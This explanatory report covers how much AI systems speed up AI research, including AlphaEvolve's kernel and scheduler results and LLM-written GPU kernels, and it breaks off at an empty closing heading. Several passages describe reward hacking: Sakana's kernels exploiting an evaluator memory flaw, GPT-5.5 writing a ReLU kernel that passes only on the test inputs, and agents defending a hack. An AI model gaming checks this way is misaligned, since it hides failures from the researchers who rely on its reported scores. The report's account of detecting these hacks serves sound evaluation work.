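# AI systems as contributors to AI research: documented cases and measured speedups

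## What AI contributes to AI research and how a speedup is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. AI systems now do part of that work. Most of them are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write computer code as well as prose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the work changed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023 the company's staff wrote their code by hand. Over the next two years they copied short snippets out of chatbots. Later versions of Claude could edit files and run programs, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase.

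Researchers call the use of AI in AI research "AI R&D automation". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for everything from a model that suggests hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers that runs whole projects. People care about it largely because it could create a loop in which each better model helps to build the next. The current speed of this loop is disputed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the current evidence as mixed.

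Part of the dispute is about what "speedup" means. One laboratory reports that a program runs 50 times as fast, and another that its engineers merge eight times as much code. Neither figure measures the speed of AI progress, though readers interpret both that way.

### How a language model is built

Few developers publish the whole process of making a model. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi is an exception, and its *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents nearly all of the process for six models.

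The work starts with ideas, such as a change to the model's design or a different mix of training text. A full training run uses too much computing power for researchers to try each idea at full size, so they run small experiments and extrapolate. The K2 Team chose its data mix this way, using the test scores it predicted for full-sized models. AI contributes least at this step. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its own agents' output by type of work, using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. However, Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

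The next step is writing the code that runs the experiments and trains the model across thousands of chips. Language models contribute most at this step, as Anthropic's 80% figure suggests.

Preparing data used to mean collecting web pages and discarding the bad ones. Models now help filter the pages and also write new text, called synthetic data. The K2 Team's software produced roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic data, including worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems.

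Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model starts with random settings and adjusts them to predict each next token in the data. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Someone has to monitor a run like this for problems. At one point the model's prediction error kept jumping, and the monitoring software restarted training from the same saved copy more than forty times. Training got past the problem only when it was restarted from an older copy. The software followed a simple rule and left an engineer to make the harder decision of how far back to go. OpenAI's researchers increasingly give this kind of monitoring to AI agents, though Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI does it.

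Post-training makes the result useful. The K2 Team made five specialised versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome, and training favours whatever worked. The team then merged the five into one and trained the merged model on demonstrations. Two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, wrote most of the tasks and demonstrations. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

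Testing is the last stage, though in practice it goes on throughout, since the team uses the results to decide what to change next. Models contribute here too, by grading. In the K2 Team's tests, GPT-5.4 scored one set of office-style tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored another. A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates the stronger from the weaker.

### Terms for an automated search

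In much of AI's contribution to these steps, a model proposes a change, a program scores it, and the best version goes into the next round.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose a laboratory wants a faster matrix-multiplication kernel. The baseline is the earlier program, method or human effort used for comparison. In this example, it could be the kernel in the chip maker's library, which takes 10 milliseconds. The evaluator is the automatic test that scores each candidate. It could be a script that gives the candidate two matrices, checks the product and records the time.

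An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. It edits the kernel, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. The scaffold is the software that gives the model these tools, along with memory and repeated attempts. A scaffold might start fifty agents at once and pass the fastest kernel on to the next fifty. Chan and colleagues warn that test results can depend on the scaffold, which makes it hard to compare models that ran in different ones.

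Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. If the evaluation script always uses the same two matrices, a kernel can store their product and return it without multiplying anything, and the evaluator will record a large speedup. The search will keep that kernel because it selects only on the score. Human checks help, and the K2 Team audited its largest model's passing solutions on one coding test for such hacks. Ryan Greenblatt writes in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that agents that inspect one another's work often fix these hacks, but that sometimes all of them end up insisting that the hack is acceptable.

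### Four quantities and one researcher

Ines is a hypothetical researcher who works eight hours a day at an AI laboratory. Before she had an AI agent, she spent four of those hours writing code and the other four reading results, deciding what to try, and talking to colleagues. Writing a script to launch an experiment used to take her an hour, and with the agent it takes six minutes.

That is a *task speedup* of 10×, the time a fixed task took before divided by the time it takes after. Suppose, generously, that the same factor holds for all her coding.

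Her *code output* is the amount of code she merges in a given period, and it depends on what she does with the time she saves. She merges ten times as much if she keeps coding for four hours a day, but no more than before if she doesn't need more scripts. Her code output can also rise without her getting more done, since an agent may use twice as many lines to do the same thing. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

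*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance raises her total useful output, with computing power held fixed. It is harder to pin down. A first estimate comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Count her old working day as 1. Coding took a share $f$ of it and has become $s$ times faster, so it now takes $f/s$. The rest still takes $1-f$. The same day's work therefore gets done faster by a factor of

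$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

For Ines, $f = 0.5$ and $s = 10$, which gives a speedup of $1/(0.5+0.05)$, or about 1.8×. Her old eight hours of work now take 4.4. A faster agent adds little more. At $s = 100$ the speedup is 1.98×, and as $s$ grows without limit, $f/s$ vanishes and leaves $1/(1-f)$, which is 2×. No coding agent can get her past that, because half of her old day wasn't spent coding. Anthropic ran into the same problem as an organisation when Claude began producing more code and human review became a bottleneck.

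The $f$ in the formula must be the share of time measured before the tool arrives. Cunningham (2026) asks in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* how the answer changes if the share is measured afterward instead, and for Ines the difference is large. If she does only her old work, coding now takes 0.4 of her 4.4 hours, or 9%. Using that share in the formula would give a speedup of 1.09×.

A bigger problem is that Amdahl's law assumes Ines does the same work as before, whereas people do more of the tasks that AI has made faster. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, separates uplift on the old tasks, uplift on the new tasks and uplift in value, and argues that uplift in value normally lies between the other two (METR, 2026). Suppose Ines still codes for four hours a day. Her uplift on the old tasks is the 1.8× from above. Her new day contains code that would once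 have taken 40 hours, plus four hours of other work, so without AI it would take 44 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 5.5× on the new tasks. If the value of her work is the square root of the product of her coding output and her other output, the rule METR uses in its own example, her uplift in value is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2×.

Value is the measure that matters, and the one people find hardest to report. When asked how much AI helps, most people will think of how long today's work would take without it, which is the 5.5× question. That answer runs high because people do some of today's work only because AI makes it quick. METR calls such a job a "Cadillac task"; Ines's might be an interactive dashboard for results she could have read in a table. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year and got a median of 3× when it asked about speed and between 1.4× and 2× when it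 asked about value in three different ways.

The square root is a fairly generous assumption. If every experiment needs exactly one script and half a day of thought, extra scripts are worthless and Ines is back under the 2× ceiling. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that her code output would then also stay below 2×, as long as she spends her time sensibly. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output doesn't fit that assumption. Either extra code has some value without a matching amount of extra thought, or a good deal of it is padding and Cadillac tasks, and probably both are true. Economists model the cases in between with production functions, which are formulas for how inputs combine into output.

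The *progress multiplier* is the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI progress as a whole. Ines may finish her script in six minutes, but it still has to wait in the same queue for chips, and a two-day training run still takes two days. Even if all her colleagues gain as much as she does, the laboratory gains less. Greenblatt and Kwa both use a rough rule that raises the labour speedup to the power 0.55 and gives the remaining weight to computing power. Under this rule, an uplift of 1.8× for everyone gives a multiplier of about 1.4×.

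Greenblatt gave his best guesses for real laboratories as of the start of April 2026. He estimated that people needed 3 to 10 times less of their own time on many individual tasks, that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic got as much done as if they worked 1.6 times as fast, and that AI progress overall was 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. These are one informed person's guesses, and the levels are out of date because models have improved a lot since then. The more important point is that the estimated speedup shrinks from individual tasks to engineers' output to overall progress.

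### Questions to put to each case

A reported speedup means little without some facts about how it came about.

1. How strong was the baseline? Ten times faster than a script nobody had ever tuned may be worth less than 1% off a kernel that specialists have worked on for years. Anthropic attaches this warning to its own test of how much Claude can speed up a small training program: the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

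2. Who measured it? Usually the developer of the system did. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong results freely, since these help with marketing and recruiting, and note that weak ones may stay unpublished.

3. How many attempts failed? Success stories get written up, which, as METR observes, makes it hard to generalise from them. Failed attempts also matter for a statistical reason. If a program's running time varies a little from run to run and an agent tries hundreds of versions, the best recorded time will beat the baseline by luck alone. METR saw this when it set agents to speed up the training of a small language model: two older models appeared to make steady progress, and all of it vanished when METR ran their final programs again.

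4. What did the search cost? The bill includes the agent's own computation, the chips for its experiments and the time of the people who set it up. In most of METR's runs the experiments alone made up around 70–90% of the cost. With the same budget, a human expert might have found more.

5. Did a later model use the result? A kernel that now runs in the training of a new model has passed a test that a benchmark record has not. The question is partly about transfer, that is, whether a gain found in one setting persists at larger scale, on other tasks or in real use. Answers can be slow to arrive, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic improvement actually made a model better.

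## AlphaEvolve: Google's search for faster kernels, schedulers and circuits

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It is an automated search in which Google's Gemini language models repeatedly rewrite a computer program and an evaluator scores each version. One of the programs it improved was part of a kernel for training Gemini. Google put the new version into production, which sped up Gemini's training by about 1%.

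Two narrower systems from the same laboratory preceded AlphaEvolve. AlphaTensor (2022) used reinforcement learning to search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. It found some, but the laboratory never managed to extend it to other problems, as New York University computer scientist Davis (2025) notes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch (2023) was more general because it paired a language model with an evaluator that the user could choose. However, it could evolve only a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from the model.

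In the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a system that works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. FunSearch had to score each candidate within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on each. AI research needs this extra time because testing a candidate may involve training a model.

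### How the search works

An engineer supplies a program that already runs, however badly, and adds comments to mark the start and end of each block of code that the models may change. The engineer also writes a function called `evaluate`, which runs the program and returns one or more scores. In the white paper's example, the program trains an image classifier and the scores measure how well it classifies.

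AlphaEvolve keeps scored programs in a database. For each new attempt, it draws one program to change and a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and some instructions. Engineers can add equations or whole research papers to the prompt. A language model can also suggest instructions, which the system evolves in a second database.

AlphaEvolve sends the prompt to a Gemini model. The white paper's experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and supplied many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower and occasionally supplied better ones. The model usually leaves most of the file unchanged and writes one or more edits, each giving an exact passage to remove and the text to replace it. For the image classifier, it doubles the number of blocks in the network from three to six and swaps the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's settings during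 training) for a newer variant.

AlphaEvolve then applies the edits and runs `evaluate` on the result. Engineers can order the tests from easiest to hardest, so that a broken program fails a small test early and never reaches the ones that need more computation. AlphaEvolve runs many candidates at once to test as many ideas as possible for a given amount of computing power.

AlphaEvolve uses two older methods to keep its database of programs varied. If it always built on its top scorer, the database would fill up with near-copies of one program, and the search would stall once no small change improved it. The first method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by some trait other than the score and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, gives program length and code complexity as examples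 of such traits. The second method splits the programs into "islands", separate populations that evolve mostly on their own. A short, fairly slow program can then survive alongside a long, fast one, and a model may later combine ideas from both.

AlphaEvolve depends on `evaluate`, and Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automatic evaluator as the system's main limitation. It is well suited to kernels, which a computer can time, but poorly suited to choosing a research direction.

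### A faster kernel for training Gemini

A chip can't hold two large matrices in its fastest memory, so the kernel that multiplies them splits them into tiles. The tiles have to be small enough to fit, but if they are too small, the chip wastes time fetching data. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip and the compiler (the software that turns source code into instructions for the chip). Engineers can let a program search for the best size, but they have to repeat the search whenever the shapes change. The alternative is a heuristic, a coded rule of thumb that picks a tile size for any shape.

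AlphaEvolve rewrote this heuristic for one important kernel. The baseline was the rule Google's experts had designed. The evaluator timed the kernel on real Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half in the search and kept the other half to test the new rule on shapes it had not been tuned for. Correctness was easy to guarantee, because a bad choice of tiles makes the kernel slow without changing the product it computes.

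Novikov and colleagues report an average kernel speedup of 23% and a 1% reduction in Gemini's overall training time. Google deployed the rule, though the white paper doesn't name the Gemini models trained with it.

The two figures together show roughly how much of the training time this kernel took up. "23% speedup" has two possible meanings. If the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell to 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of what it had been, a saving of 18.7%. Call the kernel's old share of training time $f$. Then

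$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.01,$$

which gives $f \approx 0.053$, or about 5%. If instead the running time fell by 23%, then $0.23f = 0.01$ and the share was about 4%. The rounding of the 1% matters more than the choice between these readings. Anything from 0.5% to 1.5% rounds to 1%, so the true share could lie between about 2% and 8%.

Amdahl's law applies here too. About 95% of training time went to other kernels, communication between chips and the rest of the training run, none of which the new rule changed. Even if the kernel had taken no time at all, training time would have fallen by only about 5%.

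A 1% saving is still useful at this scale because it recurs in every run that uses the kernel. A run that would have taken 100 days finishes a day early. But the effect on overall AI progress is smaller. Greenblatt and Kwa use a rough rule that gives computing power a weight of 0.45, so 1% more of it would speed up progress by less than half a percent, even if a laboratory spent all its computing power on runs like this one.

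The search also saved engineers' time, and this improvement sounds far larger. According to the white paper, the search cut the time needed to optimise the kernel from several months to days. The accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original time as "weeks" instead of months. Both comparisons are between human effort and a machine's running time, and neither includes the time people spent building the evaluator.

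The speedup of Gemini's kernel does not come from AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. As Davis points out, multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so for matrices of real numbers the new method may well need more work than Strassen's.

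### FlashAttention, data centres and a circuit

Language models use attention to relate each token to the others, and FlashAttention is the most common kernel for it. Google's engineers write the kernel in a fairly readable language, and a compiler called XLA translates it into lower-level code that people rarely edit by hand. AlphaEvolve edited that lower-level code directly. The baseline was the compiler's already heavily optimised output for one configuration of a widely used model. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 32% faster ("up to 32.5%" in the announcement) and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs 15% faster.

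Here the models were changing the computation itself, so an edit could make the answer wrong. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Novikov and colleagues don't report that Google deployed this version, but they say compilers might later include such improvements. The test involved inference (running a finished model) on graphics processors, so the speedup would not have shortened Gemini's pre-training. Faster inference can still help with reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which both require a model to generate a lot of text.

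The scheduling result is the best documented of the four. Google's data centres run on Borg, software that assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine may run out of memory while half of its processor cores sit idle, and no further job can then use those cores. Google calls such resources stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the machines available for each new job, starting from the rule already in production. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The new rule is

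$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and, other considerations aside, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, because the job would take half of its cores and hardly any of its memory, and that memory might end up stranded.

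The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. After the team tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, Google rolled it out to all its data centres. Measurements there matched the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Borg uses the rule only to rank machines that can run the job, so a poor ranking wastes capacity but can't put a job where it doesn't fit. By the time of the announcement, the rule had been in production for more than a year. Novikov and colleagues don't say how much of the recovered capacity went to AI.

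The circuit is the weakest of the four results. AlphaEvolve tried to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. It started from a design, written in the hardware language Verilog, that engineers had already optimised heavily. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But according to the white paper, the software that later turns Verilog into physical circuits had independently found the same improvement. The finished chip probably gained little or nothing from AlphaEvolve making the change earlier in the process. The white paper gives no figure for the saving.

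### Later uses at Google

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. One circuit it proposed went into the silicon, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called the design counterintuitive yet efficient. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better cache replacement policies, the rules for what to remove from fast memory when it fills up. Similar work had previously taken people months. Google gives no figures for what the circuit or the policies saved.

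It does give figures for two other uses, which help AI research only indirectly. Better housekeeping in Spanner, Google's database, cut write amplification by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data the system writes to storage for each byte it is asked to write. New compiler strategies reduced the storage space software needs by nearly 9%.

The 9% figure probably comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), and it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Magellan* used AlphaEvolve to evolve a rule for inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with the function's own code. Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the new rule produced files that were on average 8.79% smaller than those produced by the standard rule in LLVM, a widely used compiler. But Google was already using a neural network that achieved an 8.52% reduction, so the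 new rule shrank the files by only about 0.3% more. The new rule also has a practical advantage, because it is 143 lines of readable code and doesn't require engineers to embed a neural network in the compiler.

Chen and colleagues also report early tests on XLA, which compiles Google's AI models. In one, AlphaEvolve produced a rule for choosing the most efficient of many equivalent forms of a computation, and the rule did 7% better than hand-designed ones. In another, it spent a week searching for a way to divide a model's work among many TPUs. The result was about as good as the top entries in a public contest, but it was not yet part of the full compiler. Google has since built MaxKernel, a separate set of agents for TPU kernels. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports an average speedup of 2.32× over human-written versions of eight production kernels.

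### Weak baselines and unpublished failures

Google's team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Davis objects that the team published only the problems on which AlphaEvolve had improved the best known answer, and that it did not disclose the human time, computing power or number of attempts behind any result. The engineering results are even harder to judge, because Novikov and colleagues describe four successes without saying how many kernels, schedulers and circuits they tried. Davis found these results impressive but thought the white paper gave too little detail for a proper evaluation.

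The missing human time could be substantial. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead the system to valid solutions. If engineering problems need similar preparation, a few days of automated search are only part of the total time.

Weak baselines are less of a problem for the white paper's results. The team compared the new tiling rule and scheduler with the ones Google was already running, and tested both on data that the search hadn't used. Google then measured the scheduler's gain across its data centres. A saving of this kind is real even if the old rule was mediocre. But in that case it is a poor guide to future savings, because the next search will start from the improved rule and may find much less. The gains also vary a lot between organisations.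 According to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, in a search that took three weeks and nearly 6,000 candidate programs. Klarna let the system redesign much more than one tiling rule, and its pipeline probably also had more room for improvement than Gemini's.

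Another criticism is that a good language model might do as well without the evolutionary search. Novikov and colleagues tested this on two of their mathematical tasks by giving the models the same starting program every time, and the results were clearly worse. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, got more mixed results when they tried two very simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 on each problem. The first method, which asks a model for many programs and keeps the best, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on two problems. The second, which also shows the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors, did so on four.

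These findings conflict less than they seem to. The second method already reuses earlier programs, which is much of what evolution means here. One of the two tasks in Google's own test was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Both simple methods reached 438, while AlphaEvolve reached 593, probably with a far larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues argue more convincingly that how people set up a problem matters more than the search. On one problem, AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tried lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method they reran reached 0.3482. Nobody has published such a comparison for the tiling rule or the scheduler. If the same holds there, much of the credit belongs to the engineers who decided what the models could change and how to score it.

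Google's researchers have since published some failures. In *Magellan*, Chen and colleagues also tried to evolve an inlining rule that would make programs faster instead of smaller. Starting from scratch with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled at 2.4% slower than the standard rule. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, also starting from scratch, still had not beaten that rule after about a week. It beat the standard rule by 0.61% only when the researchers started it from the older model's best attempt.

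## Kernels written by language models

The AlphaEvolve search that sped up Gemini's training rewrote only the kernel's rule for choosing tile sizes. Other groups have asked language models to write whole kernels. They report speedups from a few percent to more than a hundredfold. Some of the largest came from kernels that computed nothing, but most of the variation comes from differences in the baselines.

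### What makes a kernel fast

Suppose a neural network multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices and then applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. It runs on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU), and each number takes up two bytes.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the shortest time the multiplication could take. The multiplication requires about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 138 microseconds. Reading both matrices from main memory and writing the product back takes at least 30 microseconds. The chip can do this during the arithmetic, so the minimum total time is 138 microseconds.

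ReLU needs hardly any arithmetic, but a separate ReLU kernel has to read the whole product back from memory and write it out again, which takes at least another 20 microseconds. The two kernels together therefore take at least 158 microseconds. A *fused* kernel applies ReLU to each number before writing it to memory, which avoids the extra round trip and brings the limit back down to 138. This saves at most 13%, but fusion can save much more when several operations that need little arithmetic follow one another, since each would otherwise need its own round trip.

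The 30-microsecond figure holds only if the kernel reads each input number once. A naive kernel would fetch a full row and a full column for every number in the product. Moving those 275 billion bytes would take 82 milliseconds, about 600 times as long as the arithmetic. A kernel that computes the product in 128-by-128 tiles uses each number it fetches for 128 results, which cuts the memory traffic by a factor of 128.

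Precision also affects speed. Four-byte numbers would double the memory traffic. They would also slow the arithmetic, because the chip's Tensor Cores, units that multiply small tiles, are fastest with short numbers. But shorter numbers bring larger rounding errors, so an engineer has to decide how much error the model can tolerate.

### KernelBench and its baseline

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the first widely used test of this skill, contains 250 programs written in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. A model has to write a faster version of each. Level 1 contains 100 single operations, such as one matrix multiplication. Level 2 contains 100 short sequences of operations, like the multiplication and ReLU above, and Level 3 contains 50 whole networks. The evaluator compares the outputs of the original program and the model's version on five random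 inputs, then times both.

The benchmark's measure, $\text{fast}_p$, is the share of the $N$ tasks on which the new kernel is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as PyTorch:

$$\text{fast}_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i>p\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a task that meets both conditions and 0 for any other. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and writes correct kernels for six. Three of those six run faster than PyTorch, one of them more than twice as fast. The model's $\text{fast}_0$ is then 60%, its $\text{fast}_1$ is 30% and its $\text{fast}_2$ is 10%.

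In February 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Letting them retry with error messages and timings raised $\text{fast}_1$ on Level 2 from 36% to 72%.

However, beating PyTorch is much easier than beating an expert. By default, PyTorch runs operations one at a time, each with its own kernel. Many of those kernels are excellent because NVIDIA's specialists wrote them, so a plain matrix multiplication on Level 1 is hard to improve. But on Level 2, PyTorch makes all the round trips to memory that an expert would have removed. A model can beat PyTorch there with routine fusion, much of which PyTorch's own compiler can do automatically. An engineer at a large laboratory starts from code that already has these optimizations.

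METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) appeared in the same month and showed how much the scaffold mattered. METR removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 based on more modern models, such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent made up to 300 attempts per task, often starting from one of its earlier kernels. The average speedup was 1.81× with OpenAI's o3-mini and 2.01× with the best kernel from any model, compared with 1.05× for the best kernels from the original KernelBench runs. When every attempt at a task was slower than PyTorch, METR used PyTorch's time, so its averages could not fall below 1×.

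The search cost up to $35 per agent on each task. METR calculated that optimising a program with o3-mini paid for itself once the program had run for 27 hours on an H100. That could help a small research group that would never hire a kernel engineer. But the agents still fell well short of specialists, failing to adapt the expert-written FlashAttention 2 to new constraints. METR estimated that leading laboratories spend about five engineer-years optimising inference for each model architecture.

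### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Later that February, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is the language in which programmers write kernels for NVIDIA's chips. According to *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025), the system translated PyTorch code into CUDA, improved the result by evolutionary search and then combined the best kernels.

Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, and up to five times as fast as existing CUDA kernels. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the speedup was about 57× for multiplication by a diagonal matrix but only 1.24× for a complete image model. A speedup as large as 57× is possible without cheating. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it only rescales the rows of the other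 matrix. If the reference program does a full multiplication anyway, a kernel can be much faster just by skipping the zeros.

Outside users could not reproduce some of the other speedups. One of them examined the kernels and found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluator's use of memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes how such an exploit works. The evaluator runs the PyTorch program, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory, then runs the new kernel and looks for its output in the same place. A kernel that does nothing will therefore pass, and it will be extremely fast. METR had caught one such kernel in its own study by inspecting an implausibly fast result. Sakana had also thrown out some early results that reused PyTorch's output, so it knew about the danger before the announcement.

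By 24 February Sakana had published a correction in which it acknowledged the memory exploit and said the system had found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had strengthened its evaluator and would revise its paper, and it apologised to its readers. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results pointed to gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's summary of the interview.

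In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues reported stricter tests in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. A new version of Sakana's system achieved an average speedup of 3.13× on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49×, within Ha's range, after they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had recorded speedups of 50× to 120×.

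The team then built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the starting values and input shapes. It also tests the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the model's parameters. On these tasks the system made forward passes up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, with smaller gains on backward passes. Each kernel cost about $5 in model fees and took under two hours on four GPUs. The original archive of roughly 30,000 kernels is still public, and researchers who use it have to screen it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a procedure that checks the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem. If that kernel exploits a flaw in the test or merely calls PyTorch, the procedure rejects it and tries the next fastest.

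### Stricter checks and the scores of 2026

The simplest check is to compare a kernel's time with the hardware limit. A kernel that multiplies the two matrices above in 50 microseconds must be skipping some of the work. The Stanford lab also enlarged many KernelBench tasks that had taken only millionths of a second, because those timings mostly measured the fixed time it takes to start a kernel. The ReLU task now takes about 7 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

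A third check is to test the kernel on different input values. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so this was always the right answer, and the kernel scored a speedup of 374×. The team's hidden tests also include inputs that are scaled up, scaled down or made negative. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a kernel is correct for every input.

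Some evaluators add a review of the code or of the agent's work. Lange and colleagues had language models check each kernel for errors before it ran on a GPU, which raised the share of valid forward-pass kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. A funding proposal on the grants site Manifund describes an independent kernel benchmark whose developer publishes every agent's full transcript and audits it before listing the score. He has disqualified several impressive results this way.

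Zhang and colleagues also made the baseline more realistic. KernelBench's PyTorch programs use four-byte numbers and, by default, multiply them without the Tensor Cores. One setting, TF32, moves those multiplications to the Tensor Cores at slightly lower precision and can make them up to eight times as fast. Engineers routinely turn it on, but a model that did only this would appear to have written a far better kernel.

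The researchers tested seven models in May 2026 on NVIDIA's H200 chip and kept the best of five attempts at each task. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average speedup of 1.43× under the usual rules. With the hidden tests and the stronger baseline, its average fell to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch overall. It still beat PyTorch on 52% of Level 1 tasks, 65% of Level 2 tasks and 32% of Level 3 tasks. On Level 2, the stronger baseline alone cut its average from 1.67× to 0.88×, so most of the apparent gain came from one setting missing from the usual baseline.

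But the models in this test could not run their code and revise it. Systems that search do far better. In a comparison of results on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists four systems that wrote a correct kernel for every Level 2 task and beat PyTorch on at least 97% of them. By late 2026, then, Level 2 of KernelBench is saturated as a test of whether a system can beat default PyTorch.

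The size of the speedup is harder to establish, partly because researchers average speedups in different ways. *LLM4LLM*'s own system has an arithmetic mean speedup of 22.2× on those tasks and a geometric mean of 2.7×. A few very large speedups can produce a gap like this. For speedups of 2×, 2×, 2× and 200×, the arithmetic mean is 51.5×, while the geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 6.3×. The geometric mean gives a better idea of the speedup on a typical task, though a fake 374× speedup will inflate it too.

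Tasks from real systems leave more room for improvement. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) took 30 operations in 440 input shapes from the logs of a cluster serving models to users. On a score that gave more weight to important operations, the best of six coding agents reached only about 10% of the hardware limit. The agents could write code well enough but lacked specialist knowledge. The same researchers built an agent with access to experts' notes and reference kernels, and in a case study its kernels matched or beat hand-tuned ones.

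### Results against expert kernels

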